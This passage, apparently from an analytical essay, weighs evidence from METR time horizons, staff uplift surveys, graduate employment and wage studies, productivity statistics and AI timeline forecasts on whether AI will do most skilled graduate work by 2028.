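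Cotra notes that an uplift of ten agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own uplift at about 12, but these reports are weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and framing and partly because people are bad at answering such questions. An Anthropic survey in April found an average uplift of four, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, settled on two for coding after weighing the survey against other evidence, including METR's trials.

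The square-root rule is an assumption too. 1.9 requires an even larger uplift if computing power matters more than labour, and a smaller one if it matters less. Davidson (2026) accepts METR's estimate in *Updates from METR report* and infers that computing power cannot be as tight a bottleneck as some economists have argued, though it might become one later. Someone who starts from OpenAI's success rates could instead conclude that METR's estimate is too high.

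None of this requires AI to do a researcher's whole job. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises. The index relies partly on ratings by Claude. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

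OpenAI's November survey suggests that its researchers have not reached what Cotra calls parity, the point at which losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the people would. The median of 101 respondents would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. At parity, they should be willing to give up nearly everyone. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce some of the key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later.

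## Look for the effect in graduate jobs and productivity

AI companies are unusual employers because their staff know the tools well and use models that nobody else can buy yet. If AI matched graduates at work more widely, the effect should appear in national statistics. Employers would hire fewer new graduates for the jobs AI does best, since cutting recruitment is easier than firing people. They would also pay less for the knowledge a degree certifies, and output per hour would grow faster. In American data up to late 2026, hiring is weaker in some studies but not others, the wage return to schooling has fallen slightly, and productivity growth has risen, though the rise mostly began before generative AI.

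### Exposure and comparison groups

Economists call an occupation *exposed* if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. One common score uses O*NET, an American database of the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4 rated how much of each task a language model could do, and researchers combined the ratings for each occupation. Another score counts how often people ask Claude for help with an occupation's tasks. Neither measures whether AI does the work well enough to replace anyone, and a high score may even mean AI makes the worker more valuable.

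A fall in employment in jobs exposed to AI is weak evidence of an effect from AI by itself, because interest rates and the after-effects of the pandemic also change hiring. Researchers therefore subtract the change in a comparison group. Comparing new graduates with older ones removes whatever affects all graduates, including any harm AI does to all of them. Comparing new graduates with young people who have no degree removes whatever affects all young people, but a slump among employers of graduates would still look like an effect of AI.

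### Unemployment among new graduates

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses both comparison groups. Its data come from the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, and cover people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree and have left education. It focuses on June, July and August, when a new class enters the job market and these graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

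Unemployment among recent college graduates was 7.3% in summer 2026, compared with 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

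They did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was linked to how easily people can do an occupation remotely. Firms may be less willing to hire beginners they would rarely see in the office. But occupations that people can do from home usually involve working at a computer, so they also tend to be exposed to AI, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

A change that is not statistically significant may still be real, especially when the survey includes few people from such a narrow group. The unemployment rate also counts graduates as employed if they work in jobs that don't require a degree, such as serving coffee. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that the share of recent graduates in such jobs has risen slightly over three years but is still lower than in 2017. These measures show nothing close to mass replacement of new graduates as a whole.

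### Young workers on company payrolls

The best-known evidence of harm is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study first released in August 2025 and updated a year later. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and divides occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025.

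Older workers in the same jobs had no comparable shortfall. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring rather than more departures. It was largest in jobs where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks, and this link was weaker among older workers. That pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce it.

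Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to show that AI caused the gap, and several of their checks weaken the case that it did. When they accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated difference between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9. Among occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and exposure made little difference, while exposure mattered more where fewer than 30% have degrees. Either AI affects nearly all graduate jobs or something else has hurt them. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the least exposed fifth contains hardly any graduate jobs.

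The gap also began to change before ChatGPT was released. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then lost about 30. About 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain, leaving about 17 to explain.

The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey of households. Changes to how the Census Bureau weights that survey may explain some of the difference. In professional, information and financial services, where many graduates work, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. The 19% is therefore probably too high for the whole country, but ADP's mix of clients doesn't fully explain it.

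Government payroll records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) compared industries within each state and found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. The fall was mainly because employers hired fewer people in this age group.

### Following graduates by subject

Payroll data show how many jobs employers fill, but not what happens to the people they turn away. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) follows the graduates instead. It scores each college major's exposure to AI by averaging the scores of the occupations its graduates usually enter. If half of a major's graduates entered an occupation with a score of 0.8 and half entered one with a score of 0.4, the major would score 0.6. The study then links degree records to employment and earnings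 records in every industry.

According to Hill's summary of the results in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (2026), graduates in the tenth of subjects most exposed to AI became less likely to have a job in the quarter after graduation once ChatGPT came out, and their earnings fell substantially. More of them took jobs in shops, hotels and restaurants, and fewer in technology and professional services. The losses shrank with time, partly because these graduates changed jobs more often, but did not disappear during the study. Hill thinks AI is increasingly likely to be adding to the problem, though the study can't show how much. This group's earnings had already weakened before ChatGPT.

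### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Records | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlie and Wu | Household survey to August 2026 | Unemployment of graduates aged 22–25 | No significant rise |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP payrolls to June 2026 | Jobs held at ages 22–25, by occupation | 19% shortfall in exposed occupations |
| Tucker | Government payroll records, ten quarters after ChatGPT | Jobs held at ages 22–24, by industry and state | 12% fall in the most exposed fifth |
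| Orr and colleagues | Degrees linked to earnings | Work and pay after graduation, by major | Fewer jobs and lower pay in the most exposed majors |

Employment in exposed occupations can fall without raising unemployment. In the ADP records, the two most exposed fifths of occupations employed about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. Employment in those occupations then fell by 11%, which lowered the age group's total employment by about 6 percentage points, while 10% growth in the other occupations added about 4. Total employment at these ages fell by about 2%. A graduate who manages a shop after failing to find work as an analyst adds to the shortfall in exposed jobs but is not unemployed.

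The base year matters too. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the four previous summers, three of which came after ChatGPT, so their baseline already includes any damage done in 2023 or 2024. The other studies start from 2022, near the end of a hiring boom in technology. Some of the decline they found could be due to the slump that followed, which Hill points out had begun before ChatGPT. The slump can't explain the whole decline, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the same result when they excluded computer occupations and only a slightly smaller one when they excluded technology firms.

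The decline's early start is a reason to doubt that AI's ability caused all of it. Tucker found an almost immediate deterioration after ChatGPT's release, as did Orr and colleagues. Yet even GPT-4, released four months later, had a 50% time horizon of only about four minutes, so it could not have replaced many graduates. Employers may have stopped hiring because they expected better models, or for reasons unrelated to AI. AI's ability is a more plausible cause of the later widening, which continued to mid-2026 while interest rates stabilised and then fell.

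AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some exposed jobs. But employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% across all ages, compared with 6% for the whole ADP sample. If AI could do most of a skilled graduate's work, employment should also be weaker among experienced staff in these jobs.

### What employers pay for schooling

Employers might keep hiring graduates but pay less for what they learned at college. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) looked for this in the Current Population Survey's wage data from 2018 to June 2026. Economists usually estimate the *return to schooling* by relating the logarithm of pay to years of education and experience. A return of 7.5 log points means each extra year of school goes with roughly 7.5% higher pay.

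Before ChatGPT, each year of college was worth 7.5 log points of pay in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. That return then fell by 0.55 log points relative to the least exposed quarter. If the return in the least exposed quarter didn't change, four years of college would now be worth 32% more pay (27.8 log points), down from 35% (30 log points).

In exposed occupations, the return to another year of experience also changed. It rose by 0.26 log points for people about three years into their careers, hardly changed at fifteen years and fell by 0.12 at twenty-five. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that judgement learned on the job becomes more valuable when written knowledge is easy to access, while routines built around older technology lose value. This is bad for new graduates, because employers pay less for the degree and more for early experience, which is harder to get when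 firms hire fewer beginners.

The study's model gives a rough estimate of how much AI contributes. It treats a worker's written, teachable knowledge E and the machine's knowledge M as interchangeable, so the worker supplies a share h = E / (E + M). In the simplest version, the return to schooling is proportional to h. If M was negligible before ChatGPT, a 7.3% fall in the return (0.55 out of 7.5) means that h fell from 1 to 0.927, and M is about 8% of E. If AI supplied half of this knowledge, the return would have halved. The true contribution by mid-2026 may be larger than 8%, because the estimate averages more than three years and pay adjusts slowly. Still, the fall is much smaller than one would expect if AI had already made a degree's content almost free.

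The size of the fall is uncertain. The survey records very high wages only up to a cap, and the Census Bureau changed the cap in April 2023. The change matters because the cap affects 11.5% of workers in the exposed group and 0.7% in the comparison group, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Graduate Premium* (2026). Applying the same cap throughout gives a fall of 0.53 log points, close to the main result. But a deliberately harsh check, which treats wages capped under the new rule as exact, gives only 0.09. The result held in several other tests, including one that found no similar break at the start of the pandemic.

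### Output per hour

If AI did much of the work of graduates, the economy should produce more per hour of work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8, American output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The preliminary estimate was 3.6%, so a single quarter's figure is weak evidence. Growth over the whole year was 2.4%. Since late 2019 it has averaged 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947.

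In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve judged that AI's effect on productivity was small as of about June, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. Most firms used AI lightly or not at all. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues likewise found from a survey of American executives that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than executives believed. METR's programmers had also overestimated their own speed.

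Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but did find gains of about 30% in two uses. Highfill and Samuels (2026), at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, found that AI raised productivity in their main model, but the result was less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

National productivity figures can rule out a huge effect much more easily than a modest one. Suppose that graduates' cognitive work takes up 40% of all working hours. If AI halved the time this work needs, the same output would take 20% fewer hours, and output per hour would rise by 25% (1 / 0.8). Spread over four years, that would add nearly 6 points to annual productivity growth, which would be obvious. If AI saved only 5% of that time, it would add about half a point a year, which economists could easily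 mistake for the effect of something else. The statistics are compatible with many graduates working somewhat faster, but not with AI already doing half their work across the economy.

### Whether slow adoption explains the small effects

AI might be able to do far more than employers have asked of it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they expect the pace of that transformation to depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. In medicine, AI may find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and Narayanan developed this view earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet.

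If they are right, strong AI may have only small effects on jobs at first, so small effects do not show that AI is weak. Someone could accept every result in this section and still expect AI to be able to do most graduate work by 2028. They could also doubt that AI will be doing that work by then, because a hospital or a bank may take years to change its procedures.

The best reply is that how much a firm must reorganise depends on what the AI can do. A tool that handles only parts of a job forces a firm to divide the work differently, assign someone to check the output and rewrite its procedures. An AI that could do the whole job would need less of this, because firms take on new graduates every year and already have managers, training and accounts ready for them. If Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote workers" were available and cheap, recruitment for computer-based jobs should fall sharply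 within a year or two, so the lack of such a fall is evidence that AI can't yet do whole jobs.

The strength of that evidence depends on how fast employers would have reacted. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI able to do whole jobs would have visibly raised graduate unemployment by now, and a 10% chance that AI able to do only parts of jobs would have. Someone who thought the two kinds of AI equally likely should lower the probability of whole-job AI from 50% to 31% after seeing no rise (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9)). If regulation, legal liability or secrecy would have held most employers back, the 60% should be lower and the evidence is weaker.

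The data are also slightly out of date. The payroll records end in June 2026 and the unemployment figures in August, and many employers choose their summer recruits months ahead. The best 50% time horizon was about five hours in November 2025 and up to 27 hours a year later, so these studies mostly reflect decisions made when models were much weaker. Aschenbrenner also did not expect drop-in workers until 2027 or 2028. The small effects so far are good evidence that AI does not yet match graduates in whole jobs, but weak evidence about whether it will in 2028.

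Kapoor and colleagues point to limits in AI itself as well as slow organisations. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and when they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Both limits may apply at once.

### Data that could separate ability from adoption

New firms have no old procedures to change, so if slow reorganisation is the main obstacle, firms founded since 2023 should manage with far fewer graduates than older competitors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller, more technical and more senior teams. That would fit an AI that can do beginners' work but needs experienced people to direct it. Their payroll sample includes few very small firms, so it would show little of this change.

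Freelance work offers a similar test, because a client who buys a finished report can switch to AI without reorganising anything. If AI could do such work reliably, clients should switch quickly, even while large employers hesitate. But in July, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index produced work that would have satisfied the client on only about one project in six.

The timing of gains inside firms would also help show whether organisations or the AI's ability is the obstacle. If organisations are, a firm's output per worker should keep rising for years after it adopts AI, even with an unchanged model, as staff learn to use it. If the AI's ability is, gains should level off and then jump in many firms at once when a better model comes out.

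Testing this would require matching employment records to records of employers' AI use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would ideally like frequent data on every worker's employment, age and occupation. Researchers would also need to know which AI models each employer uses and how heavily, but ADP removes firms' identities from the payroll data it shares, so nobody can match that data to firms' AI use. Even matched records could mislead, because firms that are growing anyway may also be the most eager to buy AI. A large employer could avoid that problem by introducing AI agents in randomly chosen offices and recording how many graduates each office hired over the next two years.

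## Turn the evidence into a date

A forecaster needs a trend to extend and a threshold for it to reach. Most exam scores are too close to 100% to provide that trend, so forecasters extend METR's time horizons or measures of how much AI helps programmers, or they ask experts. By late 2026, their dates ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century, though much of that range comes from people forecasting different things.

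### Extending METR's trend

The simplest forecast takes the latest time horizon and assumes that it keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kinniment and colleagues found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. A work year is about 2,000 hours, and a work month is a twelfth of that, or 167 hours. The number of doublings needed is log₂(target / 27), which gives 2.6 for a month and 6.2 for a year. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait:

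| Doubling time | Until a horizon of one work month | Until a horizon of one work year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (recent rate) | 9 months (September 2027) | 22 months (October 2028) |
| 7 months (rate from 2019 to 2025) | 18 months (June 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) |

Three of the four dates fall before the end of 2028.

An error in the 27-hour figure would change these dates little. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that uncertainty about how long tasks take people could make the best models' 50% horizons about 30% too high, and can't rule out 60%. Cutting 27 hours by 30% adds half a doubling, or less than two months at the recent rate. Cutting it by 60% adds less than five months. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for a consistent timing error would move the dates by about four months in either direction. The choice of doubling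 time matters much more, since it moves the date for a work year by 21 months.

The calculation also rests on four assumptions that matter more than the starting figure: that growth stays steady, that a 50% success rate is good enough, that the work resembles tasks a program can check, and that a horizon of some known length amounts to the ability to do a graduate's job.

The success rate and the kind of work can be varied by starting from other measurements. In May 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The success rates that OpenAI reported for its researchers' own tasks imply shorter horizons and slower growth:

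| Starting point | Horizon | Doubling time | One work month | One work year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 27 hours | 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | 3.1 hours (May) | 3.6 months (assumed) | early 2028 | early 2029 |
| OpenAI's tasks, 50% success | 2.2 hours | 5 months | spring 2029 | late 2030 |
| OpenAI's tasks, 80% success | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 | 2047 |

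The last row turns Naam's objection into a date. If AI became reliable at real work only as slowly as it seems to have inside OpenAI in 2026, a short timeline would be wrong by more than a decade, even if METR's graph kept rising on schedule. The row is not a serious forecast, because the figures behind it are extrapolated from success rates far below 80%.

Nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can do a whole job. A graduate rarely spends a year on one task. If most of the job breaks down into pieces that take a day or two, a 27-hour horizon is already long enough. But if the hard part is keeping a project on course for months while its aims change, even a one-year horizon on well-defined tasks might be too short.

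Growth could slow down or speed up. Like Aschenbrenner, *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in computing power will slow after about 2030. Its guess was that AI would need horizons of about six months to speed up companies' research roughly twofold. In November 2026 METR estimated a speedup almost that large at Anthropic, though the best public horizons were only 27 hours. Either AI starts to speed up its own development much earlier than the post assumed, or METR's estimate is too high.

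### Where progress has sped up

Using the 3.6-month rate for all graduate work assumes that progress has sped up generally. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested that assumption in April on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's 50% horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well each predicted the next six months, then repeated the test after adding each new result. This is a better test than seeing which curve fits all the data, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly.

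Progress had sped up on three of the measures. A pair of straight lines fit the data best, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, and they give very different forecasts. One of them, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a definite date. The data available in April were not enough to determine which curve to extend.

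Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, had not sped up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which companies train their models. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. But the other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. The 3.6-month rate is therefore a reasonable assumption for closing accounts or repairing software, but optimistic for advising a client.

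### The AI Futures Project's model

Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, tries to include what the simple calculation leaves out, above all AI's contribution to its own development. Its main milestone is the *Automated Coder* (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The model works roughly as follows:

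1. Estimate how much effective compute an AC would need.
2. Project the growth of effective compute from trends in computing power and the number of human researchers.
3. Increase that growth as AI takes over more of the research.
4. Repeat the simulation with different plausible values for everything uncertain. The share of simulations that reach AC by a given date is the probability of AC by then.

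The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Three revisions in 2026 reversed most of this change.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. At that stage they estimated the date of the first step from METR's time horizons. Both had shortened their estimate of the doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4. He had also reduced, from three years to one, the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

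Steady doubling would put the date in autumn 2029, more than a year after his median. The best 80% horizon in April was about 1.5 hours, so reaching a work year would take 10.4 doublings, or 42 months at 4 months each. Most of the difference between the two dates presumably comes from the model's assumption that doublings will become faster, and forecasters disagree strongly about how much faster.

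In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) turned to a different measure, uplift in coding, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They gave this disagreement as one reason. Another was that nobody could say what horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 to get AI's contribution and assume that this remainder doubles at a steady rate.

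Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. AI's contribution therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows which of them matter:

| Estimate changed | Date of AC |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | April 2030 |
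| Present uplift of 4, the average in Anthropic's April survey | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 at AC, the full model's median | September 2028 |

The level that counts as an AC matters least, which is an advantage over time horizons. The present uplift matters most, and its estimate comes partly from asking people how much AI helps them, which they judge badly. The doubling time also depends on such surveys. The uplift reported by Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling of AI's contribution about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newest model was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The doubling time would be unaffected if staff had always exaggerated AI's contribution by the same factor, but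 too short if they exaggerated more as the tools became more impressive.

The full model gave similar results, and each forecaster then adjusted them for whatever it might leave out:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

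The three agree fairly well on how soon AC could come, but hardly at all on how late. Lifland chose a later date partly because of his experience with the group's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone. He had said 2030 because of a general worry about mistakes, and by August he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability that AC would arrive by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

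Kokotajlo became more confident because forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and the revenue of AI companies all gave him nearly the same date. They agree partly because each only sets how much effective compute an AC needs, and the same projection then turns that amount into a date. He also chose the estimates for all three, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing them.

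### The revision of November 2026

The August forecasts were out of date in less than three months. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

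All the forecasters in the group now expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. SAR is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. The group also sees a 35% to 65% chance that *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Most of their methods extend a recent trend:

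| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations in which AI's effect in November matches METR's estimate | February 2027 |

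The apparent agreement between these five methods depends heavily on what happened at one company, Anthropic. If its recent progress had an unusual cause, such as reasoning training that produced gains a year later than OpenAI's did, several of the dates would be wrong for the same reason. METR also based its estimate mainly on evidence that Anthropic has not let it publish.

The February date relies on the few simulations that matched an observation the model gave less than a 4% chance. Those simulations may be the right ones, or the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the mismatch and reached no firm conclusion. Their estimate moved later when they kept only simulations that also had AI speeding up progress 1.2 times in May.

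The case for moving SAR so far forward depends heavily on the 1.7 figure. METR thought overall progress could be only 1.3 times as fast as before. AI's share would then be about 1.24, hardly more than the 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues used for May, and most of the case would disappear.

Other forecasters who accept METR's estimate differ about its consequences. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years and wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, but he is only moderately more inclined to think that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

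All the AI Futures dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. The group wants governments and companies to pause or slow development. If they did, AC or SAR would come later, but the delay wouldn't be evidence that the model was wrong.

### A panel that expects 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human work. More than half the panel must agree that all these conditions have been met.

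The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a date of 2047. Reports of the survey tend to quote the years without the 80%. The experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065, always supposing that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the year by which they think AGI more likely than not is in the late 2050s. (Multiplying one median by another is only approximate.)

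The panel expected narrower milestones much sooner. The median expert expected AI to reach 80% success by 2030 on software tasks that take a person eight hours, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. They therefore expected a gap of about two decades between AI that reliably does a day's programming and AI that beats the best tenth of professionals at everything done on a computer or on paper.

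By a rough calculation, most of the gap between the superforecasters' 2047 and the November 2027 date Kokotajlo gave in August comes from their different endpoints. He thought an AC would need an 80% horizon of about a work year, which is eight doublings beyond eight hours. If each doubling takes 4 to 7 months, superforecasters who expect eight hours in mid-2028 should expect a work year between early 2031 and early 2033, three to five years after his date. The other 14 to 16 years of the gap come from asking about every occupation instead of software.

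Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, whereas the experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Different definitions don't explain this gap, because TED-AI is at least as demanding as the institute's AGI. The two groups disagree about what happens once AI can do AI research. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to remove the remaining obstacles within about a year, while the panel apparently expects those obstacles to last for many years.

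The milestone that matters for a short timeline is AI doing most of an ordinary skilled graduate's work, and neither of these milestones is quite that. AI could reach it long before it beat the best tenth in every occupation, so the panel would presumably give it an earlier date. The survey also closed before AI's major results in mathematics and METR's assessment of Anthropic, either of which might have changed some answers.

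### How earlier forecasts turned out

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its authors to compare its pace with that of real events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the forecast pace. At that rate, 12 months of change in the scenario would take about 18 months. With data to July, the figure was about 75%, and in August their group gave a range of 70% to 90%.

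The average combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The speedup of AI research from using AI was well behind the forecast, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of where it started. That result deserves more weight than the others, since the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up AI research. The authors were also grading themselves, and averaging differently raised the 65% to 75% or 84%.

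Even so, 65% to 75% is a good record for such an extreme scenario. A forecaster who expected no notable progress in 2025 would have done far worse. If events continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, AC would come in mid-2027. At 60%, it would come in early 2028.

A larger group did about as well on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median predictions of 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, with the results at the end of that year:

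| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Half of these forecasters expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The half with earlier dates predicted the benchmarks slightly less accurately than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Skill at forecasting test scores is therefore a poor guide to whose timeline to trust. As Epoch AI points out, someone can expect scores to rise fast and still have a long timeline because they think benchmarks reveal little about progress towards such machines.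 The revenue result is some evidence against that position, since customers spent about twice as much on AI as even this optimistic group had expected.

Superforecasters and AI experts have tended to underestimate how well AI will do on tests. Both groups gave low odds to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups to predict the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos before the survey closed. This record is a reason to move the panel's date for eight-hour software tasks earlier. It is a weaker reason to move the date for AGI, because the panel has no comparable record of underestimating how well AI can do whole jobs.

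Aschenbrenner's record is also mixed. The *Retrospective Book Review*, written in autumn 2025, named the Olympiad gold as the biggest surprise among the exam results that matched his prediction, but found that his explanation had held up less well. GPT-4.5, a larger model trained mostly in the old way, disappointed, and most of the gains came from unhobbling, such as teaching models to reason before they answer. The exam results are therefore weaker support for his calculation of future effective compute than they seem. The review also questioned whether drop-in remote workers would arrive on schedule, because agents still mostly failed at tasks on the internet.

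The direction of recent revisions doesn't help much either. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Its author points out that anyone who could predict the direction of a forecaster's next revision should make that change immediately. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved about two years earlier between January and August 2026, but his dates had moved later in 2025, so nobody could safely assume that the new trend would continue.

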